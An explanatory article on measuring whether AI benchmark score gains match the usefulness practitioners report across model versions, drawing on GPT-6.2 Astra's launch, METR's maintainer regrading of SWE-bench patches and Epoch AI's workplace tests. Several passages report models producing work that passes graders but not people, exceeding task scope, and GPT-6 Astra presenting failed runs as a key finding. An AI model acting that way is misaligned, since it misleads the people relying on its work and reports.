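# Measuring whether AI benchmark gains match the usefulness that practitioners report from one model version to the next

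## What a benchmark score reports and what a practitioner judges

Companies publish benchmark scores with almost every new version of an AI language model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic grader, and a model's score is the share of those tasks that it solves. Buyers and researchers use the scores to compare a version with its predecessor or with a rival released around the same time. Practitioners, who work with the model every day, sometimes report that a new version with higher scores is no more useful than the old one, or is worse to work with. Measurement is needed to tell whether such a divergence is real. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where both benchmarks and records of use are plentiful.

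### The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra

A recent case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026 with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and scores it five points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

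Early testers were much less pleased. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who had early access, called the model basically unusable eight minutes after launch, according to a Chinese press account, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it unstable and odd. The developer Theo Browne, who has spent more than $300,000 on model usage trying to rewrite the TypeScript language's software in Rust, called it OpenAI's worst release ever. Another Chinese report, 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), describes a seven-day test that made no progress. Others complained about poor communication and about work that looked better to an automatic grader than to the person who had asked for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who gathered many of these reactions, wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its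 Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly conceded this at launch, saying the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

Astra also received praise, some of it from its critics. Browne disliked the model but credited it with catching problems in code that other models miss, writing better code, and operating a computer remarkably well. In 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026), a reviewer who tried the model thought the bad press was somewhat unfair.

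Reports like these are a good reason to look for a divergence, but they cannot establish one. People who post in launch week are self-selected, and a developer whose session went well has little reason to write about it. There is also no comparison group. Suppose that one user in fifty loses an afternoon to a stalled job, under both the old version and the new one. A launch that draws a million people to try the model then produces 20,000 lost afternoons and many angry posts, with no change in quality. Some controlled comparisons exist, such as Epoch AI's test of Astra on tasks from its own staff's work, but launch-week posts are not controlled. Mowshowitz's statement that "Some people like it, but the majority do not" is an informed reader's impression of self-selected posts.

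Some of the complaints may not concern the new version. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI新模型跑分全球第二，网友却骂“还不如豆包”，开发者弃用Codex* (2026), a roundup of Chinese developer forums, describes a programmer who spent a whole morning cutting code that OpenAI's coding tool Codex had written the day before from about 200 lines to fewer than ten. The story comes from a thread that a departing subscriber started days before GPT-6.2 came out.

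The contrast between score and reception is also weaker than the headlines suggested. On a separate Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis found Astra level with its predecessor and Sol three points below its predecessor. Coding made up a quarter of the overall index when Artificial Analysis (2026) described its composition in October. With that weighting, the overall score can rise five points without any change in coding if the other three quarters gain about 6.7 points on average. A developer who saw no improvement in Astra's coding therefore agreed with the coding benchmark. The stronger claim, that Astra was worse, still needs explaining.

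### How a coding benchmark produces a score

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built in 2023, set the pattern for many later coding tests. It contains 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, and must produce a patch, which is a set of edits to that code.

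The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Others passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and there is no partial credit. A model that solves 1,147 of the 2,294 tasks scores 50%.

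The field adopted this procedure because it is strict and easy to repeat. However, a ten-line patch and a 200-line patch get the same score if both pass, though the longer one may take a colleague a morning to review. The score also doesn't reflect whether the code is readable or whether the model described its work accurately. Newer tests are meant to capture some of this. For example, FrontierCode 2.0, which makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis index, grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it.

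A coding score also depends on the harness, the software around the model. A language model on its own only produces text. The harness gives it instructions, opens files, runs commands and returns error messages so that the model can try again. Artificial Analysis, for instance, ran the GPT-6.2 models in OpenAI's Codex harness at the highest effort setting. Companies often change the model and the harness at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the previous version, reports that tasks on a web-browsing benchmark finished 1.9 times as fast as before, and credits the combination of the new model and an updated harness. A reader cannot tell from that figure how much the model contributed.

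Faults in the harness, the software that runs a model, can easily look like faults in the model. One developer in the 凤凰网科技 roundup switched from GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol and watched Codex repeatedly compress its record of the conversation. In nine minutes it processed about 4.44 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and gave no answer. The log contained a warning that the software did not recognize the new model and had switched to substitute settings. The developer had a bad first day with GPT-6.2, but it would be rash to count that as evidence about the model.

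### Three quantities

A benchmark score is distinct from both perceived usefulness and realized output. Perceived usefulness is how helpful practitioners say a model is, in ratings, votes or surveys. Realized output is what gets done with the model, as measured by the time a job takes, the work that others accept, or the value produced. The three need not rise together, though people tend to assume they do. The table illustrates this with an imagined software team. The first row gives the team's figures with the old version of a model, and each later row describes a different way the upgrade might go.

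| | Benchmark score | Team's rating (out of 10) | Changes merged per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 7 | 20 |
| New version, case A | 70% | 5 | 20 |
| New version, case B | 70% | 7 | 16 |
| New version, case C | 60% | 9 | 16 |

In case A, the new version fixes harder bugs but explains them so badly that the team resents using it. The team's output doesn't change, because it was already limited by how many changes the team could review in a week. In case B, the new version's patches pass more tests but are much longer. Reviewers spend hours more on them, yet drafts arrive so quickly that nobody feels slower. In case C, the new version has no new abilities but has a pleasant, confident manner. The team likes it and checks its work less, then spends part of each week fixing its mistakes.

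A survey alone would catch case A, miss case B and lead to the opposite of the correct conclusion in case C. Counting only merged changes would reveal nothing wrong in case A, even though the team is unhappy and may soon cancel its subscription.

The Technology Acceptance Model, a standard account of why people take up new software, separates perceived usefulness from perceived ease of use. Many of the complaints about Astra seem to concern ease of use, since Browne's list of its merits reads like a description of a useful tool. A single question about whether people like a model will mix usefulness with ease of use.

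How easy a model is to work with depends partly on its collaborative dispositions, such as whether it asks when a request is unclear, stays within the scope of the task and reports failure truthfully. SWE-bench barely tests these dispositions because the model has no user to ask and the grader does not read its report. In daily use, they can determine whether a job gets finished. One developer asked GPT-6.2 Sol for a progress report partway through a long task. The model wrote the report and stopped working, which GPT-6.1 Sol had not done the day before.

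Benchmarks can test how a model tends to behave, though the results may not match what users say. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported on a benchmark called GDPx, on which Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, about four times the previous best. It did so largely because it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz, who quotes the result, still judges the model "pretty misaligned" and prone to wander beyond its task. Both assessments could be right, since a model that asks permission before touching a patient's file may still rewrite half a codebase without asking.

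### Construct validity

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. SWE-bench is a sound measure of whether patches to old Python issues pass certain tests. Using it as a measure of skill in software engineering needs further evidence, for instance that models with higher scores also produce work that maintainers accept.

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that such evidence is mostly missing. Their May 2026 position paper assembles 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which a system did well on its tests but disappointed in use. One is GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Models of its kind scored well on tests of whether code works, but about 40% of the solutions in a security study contained vulnerabilities. Another is a model from the health-records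 company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis. It had strong results in internal validation, but in practice it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients.

Mondal and Bhardwaj sort the failures into three types. In "proxy displacement", a measure that is easy to compute replaces what people care about, as when working code is taken to be secure code. "Temporal collapse" means mistaking performance with the tool at hand for lasting ability; a student may finish an exercise with a chatbot and be unable to repeat it a month later. "Distributional concealment" occurs when a good average hides bad results for particular groups.

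Their remedy is to measure utility, which they define as a change in what a person can do:

U = C(after) − C(before)

Here C is a list of indicators, such as decision quality or retention of a skill, for a given person, goal, setting and time. The "before" term can be the person's ability before they first used the system, to measure lasting change, or their ability without help at the same moment, to measure the value of assistance. The paper gives the example of an invented coding assistant that a company might give to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that it solves 89% of benchmark problems and that tickets close 32% faster. Utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. These numbers are also invented, and the paper does not run the full procedure on a real assistant.

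Mondal and Bhardwaj agree that harder, cleaner benchmarks would help, but argue that they would not close the gap, because no amount of difficulty turns a measure of fluency into a measure of correctness, and a test taken once cannot show what happens to a person's skills over a year. This seems right, but their cases are weaker evidence than they seem. They picked cases of failure, so the collection cannot show how often a good score goes with a good result. The sepsis model is also not generative AI. Both that case and Copilot's are level gaps, meaning differences between two measures of one system at one time. A tool can be far less useful than its score suggests and still improve as fast as its score from one version to the next.

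### What practitioners do with scores

People who choose models for a living seem to know much of this already. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against them, including professors, engineers, policy researchers, a nurse and a venture capitalist. All of them used scores to compare models, but few took a score as a measure of how good a model is in absolute terms.

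Academics trusted benchmark scores the most. In research a better score was enough to call a model good, and one team lead said that an academic paper that fails to beat the benchmark will not get published. In product and policy work, a low score could stop a model from being used, but a high one did not guarantee that it would be. One engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, while a software developer had never seen anyone decide a launch on a benchmark. Many built private tests closer to their own tasks, and participants in every group wanted human evaluation alongside automatic evaluation. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the paper's co-authors, later wrote in *compass and certificate* that a benchmark "can guide progress without certifying readiness".

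The study included only nineteen interviews, recruited participants partly through personal networks, and dates from September 2024, well before Astra. The interviews illustrate how people reason, and one remark bears directly on comparing versions. A senior engineer likened a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing two people's health. In this analogy, successive versions in a series are the closest AI equivalent to the same person a week later. A machine learning manager in the study also said that benchmarks answer the question of how a new version compares with the previous one.

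Practitioners already discount a benchmark score as a forecast of how a model will do in their own work, but they still rely on it to judge which of two versions is better. A case where the higher-scoring version served people worse would therefore be more serious than the gaps in Mondal and Bhardwaj's collection.

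## Stating the comparison before collecting data

The claim that a new version "scores higher but is no better" can mean several things, and data that would confirm one meaning can be irrelevant to another. It helps to write the claim down as a formula before collecting data, because afterwards it is tempting to settle for whichever pattern turned up.

### Level gap, trend gap and rank reversal

Let B(v) be the benchmark score of version v and R(v) its mean user rating. The two have different units, so comparing their sizes requires a common scale. One option is to choose a reference group of models and measure how far each version stands above the group's average, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the group spreads):

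b(v) = (B(v) − group average of B) / group standard deviation of B

The standardized rating r(v) comes from R(v) in the same way. The definitions are then:

- Level gap of version v: b(v) − r(v)
- Trend gap from version v to version w: [b(w) − b(v)] − [r(w) − r(v)]
- Rank reversal between v and w: [B(w) − B(v)] × [R(w) − R(v)] < 0

The product in the last line is negative when one measure rises and the other falls. In the invented example below, the reference group has a mean benchmark score of 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a mean rating of 3.90 stars, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

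| Version | Benchmark score | Mean rating (out of 5) | b | r | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3.90 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 70% | 4.00 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 80% | 3.95 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Version 1 has a level gap because it beats the group on the benchmark but only matches it in ratings. From version 1 to version 2, both measures rise by one standard deviation, so the trend gap is zero. A user who complains that version 2 is less useful than its score suggests is right, but this was equally true of version 1. From version 2 to version 3, the trend gap is 1.5, and there is a rank reversal because the score rises while the rating falls. Someone who skipped version 2 would see the same trend gap but no reversal, because version 3 beats version 1 on both measures.

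In these terms, "no more useful than the last one" alleges a trend gap, and "worse than the last one" alleges a rank reversal.

### Why points and stars do not subtract

Version 3 gained 10 benchmark points and lost 0.05 stars. Subtracting one change from the other is meaningless because they have different units. Standardizing puts them in the same units, but the result then depends on the reference group. If the group's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.05 stars instead of 0.10, the trend gap from version 1 to version 2 would be −1.0, and ratings would seem to have improved faster than the score. An analyst who chooses the group after seeing the results can therefore choose one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

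Comparing signs (did both measures go up?) or ranks avoids this problem. The order of the three versions is 3, 2, 1 on the benchmark and 2, 3, 1 in the ratings, whatever the reference group. However, signs and ranks don't show how big a change was.

Averaging star ratings can also mislead, because nobody knows whether the step from three stars to four is as large as the step from four to five. Suppose ten people rate the old version, five giving it 3 stars and five giving it 5, and all ten give the new version 4. Both versions average 4.0, but the new one did better if the step from 3 to 4 matters more to users, and the old one did better if the step from 4 to 5 matters more. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that averaging such ratings can create false alarms, hide real differences and even put two groups in the wrong order. They recommend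 an ordered-probit model, which treats each star as a band on a continuous scale and estimates where the bands begin and end. Averages often hold up in practice, and readers can check them if the study also publishes how many people gave each number of stars.

Another way to handle the different units is to correlate the change in benchmark score with the change in rating across types of task, such as writing tests or fixing bugs. This shows whether the types with large gains on one measure also have large gains on the other. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) did this with seven task types for two pairs of models. They report a correlation of 0.66 for the first pair and −0.18 for the second, so the two measures seem to agree only for the first.

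Seven data points are too few to support that reading. The 95% interval around 0.66 runs from about −0.18 to 0.94. For the second pair, the seven changes printed in the paper actually give a correlation of about +0.30, and leaving out one task type (repairs to automated build checks) changes it to about −0.35. A correlation also doesn't reflect changes that all task types share, so it would stay the same if every rating fell by half a star.

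### The error in a benchmark lead

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, starts from two scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks: 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. The lead is 10.8 points. If the tasks are a random draw from all those that the benchmark might have contained, each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

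√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. This comes to 1.48 points for Fable 5 and 1.71 for Opus 4.8. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the lead is √(1.48² + 1.71²) = 2.26 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 6.4 to 15.2 points. Fable 5 is clearly ahead, but its true lead could be some 40% smaller or larger than the headline figure.

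Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a calculation that gives a narrower interval. Both models attempt the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so some of the chance variation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the correlation between the two models' results were 0.5, the interval would shrink to about 7.7 to 13.9 points. But the calculation needs each model's result on each task, which an outsider with only the two headline scores doesn't have.

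Neither interval accounts for faults in the tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) audited these same 731 tasks and repaired or dropped 480 of them. In 141 cases, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. For example, one task told the model to fall back on a folder's name. Models returned "Sample.app" as instructed, but the test marked them wrong because it expected "Sample". Adding more tasks of this kind would narrow the interval without making the score more accurate.

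The repaired benchmark has the opposite problem, a ceiling effect, because scores are already so close to the maximum that a better model can barely raise them. Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%), so a successor twice as good at software engineering could gain at most 0.6 points. A ceiling can also hide differences between lower-scoring models. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash score 96.9% and 94.9% on the full set, but Astra solves 46 of the 51 hardest tasks and Gemini solves 30.

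User ratings have a ceiling too, since a person who gave the old version five stars out of five cannot rate the new one higher. If ratings are near their ceiling and the benchmark is not, a steady improvement in the model will produce a trend gap even though users benefit from every step. The room left on each measure is worth checking before data collection starts.

### How many ratings it takes

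Suppose that a company wants to know whether users rate a new version 0.2 stars higher than the old one. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. The number of ratings needed for each version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of individual ratings and d is the difference to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% test and the 80% power. With s = 1.2 stars, which is plausible for a five-star scale, and d = 0.2, the answer is about 565 rated sessions per version. Most users ignore the request for a rating. At the rate of about one session in twenty that Chen and colleagues saw, the company needs about 11,300 sessions with each version.

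Smaller studies can detect only larger effects. With 150 ratings per version, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 0.4 stars. The old model already averages about 4.1 out of 5, so the new one would have to average about 4.5 for the study to detect an improvement, which is a large gain so near the top of the scale.

Because d is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as much data. The same rule applies to benchmarks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. According to the power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain on this benchmark takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain takes about 36.

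All these figures assume independent observations, but a user who rates five sessions is partly repeating the same opinion. If each user rates five sessions and ratings from the same user have a correlation of 0.4, the company needs 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 times as many ratings, or about 1,470 per version. Miller found the same problem in benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage of text. On one reading test, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

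### What to hold fixed

A large sample reduces chance error, but it cannot rescue a comparison in which something other than the model changed.

The harness is the most obvious candidate. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). This 9.5-point difference is almost as large as Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8. It may overstate the usual effect of a harness, since many published comparisons rest on single runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same setup.

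Some effects were large, but their direction depended on the model. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below its rivals with one model and 14 points above one of those rivals with another model. A harness that suited the old version may therefore lower the new version's score. The safest design is to test both versions in the harness that practitioners use, run each at least twice, and treat any change of harness as a separate experiment.

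Effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before and during a task, can matter even more. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as coworkers in an organization, raising effort from low to the highest setting added 26.3 points to Claude Opus 5.5's score and 13.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra's. If a company publishes scores at maximum effort and its customers work at a lower default, the difference in effort accounts for part of the gap they notice between the published gains and their own experience.

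Higher effort also doesn't always improve results. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol from its "high" to its "xhigh" setting on 89 terminal tasks. The model solved five tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had solved, though with one run per task, some of that change is luck. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the model solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest setting. Researchers comparing two versions should therefore decide whether to hold the effort setting or the spending per task constant. The same setting can cost very different amounts in two models, so a version that is better at the same setting may not be better at the same price.

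Task mix causes trouble whenever people choose which model to use. Developers tend to save a stronger model for harder problems. In this invented example, the new version is better at both easy and hard tasks:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) | 19 of 20 succeed (95%) |
| Hard tasks | 10 of 20 succeed (50%) | 48 of 80 succeed (60%) |
| All tasks | 82 of 100 succeed (82%) | 67 of 100 succeed (67%) |

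The new version's overall success rate is 15 points lower only because it received four times as many hard tasks. If each version had received 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, the expected rates would have been 70% for the old version and 77.5% for the new one. Assigning versions at random removes this problem. If that is impossible, an analyst can compare results within each type of task and weight the types the same way for both versions, but this corrects only for recorded differences in difficulty.

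People who switch to a new version in its first week may be more skilled, more demanding or more curious than those who wait. It is therefore better to follow the same users across both versions than to compare early adopters with everyone else.

The study needs one main outcome, chosen in advance. A team that tests five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. If it can also choose among ratings, merged changes and time saved after seeing the data, it can find support for almost any conclusion about the upgrade.

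### Reading a null result

Suppose the company collects 150 ratings per version and the new version averages 0.1 stars higher. With the same standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to +0.37 stars. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. The company would be wrong to announce that the upgrade made no difference, because the data are compatible with a gain of 0.37 stars, nearly twice what it hoped to detect. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against "no difference" but never for it.

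Chen and colleagues compared two successive Claude models using user ratings alone and found the newer one 3.9% ahead, with an interval from −4.0% to +11.8%. When they added predicted ratings for the many sessions that users had not rated, the interval narrowed to +2.0% to +8.1%. A reader who had taken the first result as proof of no improvement would have had to retract that conclusion.

A useful report of a null result gives the interval and the largest effect within it. In the example of 150 ratings, the report would read, "We found no significant difference, but cannot rule out a gain of up to 0.37 stars."

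A study can use an equivalence test to support the stronger claim that two versions are practically equal. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.2 stars, and then checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2, which would rule out both a gain and a loss of that size. With 2,000 ratings per version and an observed difference of 0.02 stars, the interval would run from −0.04 to +0.08, and the company could fairly call the versions equivalent for its users. Liu and Han report harness differences this way, and on their larger task set they could bound eight of twelve within 5 points.

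A significant benchmark gain alongside a non-significant change in ratings does not establish a trend gap, because there may be too few ratings to detect a change. The trend gap needs its own confidence interval. In the table of three versions, the gap from version 2 to version 3 was 1.5 standard deviations. If the scores came from 731 tasks and the ratings from 150 sessions per version, the gap's 95% interval would run from about −1.3 to 4.3, and nearly all of that uncertainty would come from the ratings. The rank reversal is even less certain, because it depends on a fall of 0.05 stars. Detecting a fall that small would take about 9,000 rated sessions per version, which means about 180,000 sessions per version if one user in twenty leaves a rating.

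## Regrading benchmark work by the standard of the people who would use it

Regrading can compare two versions with far less data than user ratings need, sometimes with a few hundred judgments. It keeps the benchmark's tasks and the models' answers, but replaces the automatic grader with the people who would have to use the work. In software these are a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The procedure is as follows:

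1. Run both versions on the same tasks in the same harness, and keep the outputs that the automatic grader passed.
2. Remove any sign of who or what produced them, and mix in human work on the same tasks that the project accepted in the past.
3. Ask the people responsible for such work to accept or reject each item as they normally would, with a reason for each rejection.
4. Have them check some of the outputs that the grader failed, in case it rejected good work.
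5. Compare the share of AI work they accept with the share of human work they accept a second time.

If reviewers reject 60% of a model's patches, the model may be poor or the reviewers may be too strict. Having them also grade human work already known to be acceptable helps to distinguish these explanations. Hiding whether a person or a model produced each item keeps the reviewers' opinions of AI from affecting their verdicts.

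### METR's maintainer study

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, did a study of this kind in March 2026 using SWE-bench Verified, the screened set of 500 tasks, which OpenAI had retired a month earlier. METR recruited four active maintainers from three Python projects that supply 95 of the 500 tasks: two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (software testing).

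The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them which changes came from AI. They could not run their projects' usual automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. Two choices favored the models. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any, and it removed stray debugging files.

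The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches, mixed in with the AI work, that the projects had originally accepted. They accepted only 68% of them. They judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they did not think the rejected ones were bad. Much of the disagreement was about finishing touches, on which maintainers differ.

METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, passes the tests on 60 and has 34 patches accepted. If reviewers accept only 68% of adequate patches, 34 acceptances suggest about 50 adequate ones, so the adjusted merge rate is 34 / 0.68 = 50%. The gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate shrinks from 26 percentage points to 10. This calculation assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch, but the estimate would fall only to about 48% if they accepted one in ten of the bad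 patches that passed the tests.

Across the five models, the adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The 68% acceptance rate for human patches comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error leaves that uncertainty out. The gap in level is still solid, because it would be about 18 points if the true rate were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%. It would disappear only if the maintainers had rejected more than 60% of the human patches.

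METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. Maintainers reviewed 31 of these failed patches, covering 27 issues, and the tests had failed a valid fix on only one of those issues. Correcting for this barely changes the results.

### Why the trend gap is uncertain

The difference between the two measures' trends matters more to someone comparing a new version with an old one. METR fitted a straight line to each measure against the models' release dates. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about −1 to 20 points a year, and METR calls the evidence weak.

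GPT-5 accounts for much of the result. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, GPT-5 dropped out, leaving four Claude models, and the trend gap fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. GPT-5 arrived near the end of the period and passed about as many tests as Claude Opus 4, but maintainers judged its code quality to be much worse, which pulled down the end of the merge-rate trend. The results also differ across the three projects. The merge rate fell behind the test score by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest, but gained on it by 12 points a year in scikit-learn.

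The trend gap also depends on dividing the merge rates by 0.68. Without that adjustment, the gap is 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6, which is statistically significant. The adjustment makes every merge rate, and the yearly increase in merge rates, about 47% larger.

A real trend gap could arise even if passing patches stayed equally acceptable. METR's two sets of figures imply that the test score rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted merge rate by about 18, a gap of about 10 points. On average, the adjusted merge rate was about 57% of the test score. If that fraction had been the same for every model, the merge rate would have risen by only 16 points a year, and the gap would have been 12 points. Because the measured gap is slightly smaller, the newer models' passing patches were at least as acceptable as the older ones', although a buyer who expected the merge rate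 to rise by 28 points a year would be disappointed.

### What changed from one version to the next

METR also asked for the main reason for each rejection. One reason was poor code quality, meaning that the patch was wordy, hard to maintain or out of line with the project's conventions. More serious reasons were that the patch broke other code or did not fix the problem, despite passing the tests.

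The table shows how many patches from each model passed the tests. It also gives two estimates of each model's time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model, by release date | Patches passing the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
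| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, maintainers accepted many more patches, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. The upgrade to Opus 4 resembles what disappointed users describe, because the benchmark score exaggerated the improvement. Nine more patches passed the tests, but maintainers accepted hardly any more, because on many tasks where the earlier model failed outright, Opus 4 wrote working code of poor quality. The score understated the upgrade to Sonnet 4.5, since only three more patches passed and most of the improvement was in code quality.

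Some rankings by time horizon even reverse. GPT-5 has a longer time horizon than Opus 4 when tests grade the patches, but a shorter one when maintainers do. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and some of the horizons fall outside the range of the data. Comparisons between neighboring versions are also uncertain, because with about 60 reviewed patches per model, the share that maintainers accept has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

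METR's main caveat is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can revise a patch after reading the reviewer's comments. Better instructions or a second round might have fixed many of the faults, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. But each extra round requires someone to read the patch, explain what is wrong and read it again. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

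### The 2025 forerunner and the cost of a rejection

METR had tried a smaller version of the idea in August 2025. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR staff gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects that had taken part in METR's trial of developer productivity. The model passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. The staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation.

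The 2025 result of zero out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 60%. The reviewers were METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, and they had no human patches to calibrate against. The tasks were also much larger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The rise from zero in 2025 to roughly half in 2026 is therefore not evidence of progress.

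METR's earlier study also estimated how long each patch would take to repair. The four passing patches needed 26 minutes of work on average, while the tasks had taken the original developers about 1.3 hours. In one case, the model wrote a correct function for cutting text without splitting emoji, but the function did work that an existing helper could have done, and the patch lacked tests and documentation. Repairing it was estimated to take 15 minutes. A rejected patch can therefore save time, as long as reading it takes less time than it saves. These estimates are rough guesses by people who compared the AI's patch with the finished human one. Still, a model version that halved repair time would be more useful even if maintainers rejected every first draft.

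### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Employers can also regrade AI work outside software, as the research group Epoch AI has done with its own staff's tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an early attempt, which covered one researcher's work. By October 2026 the test had grown to eleven tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each of six models received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

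The graders scored each model by the share of requirements it met on a rubric of what Epoch would expect from an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that even the best average in October, 65%, is a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs from a person. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

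In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach contractor level in analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

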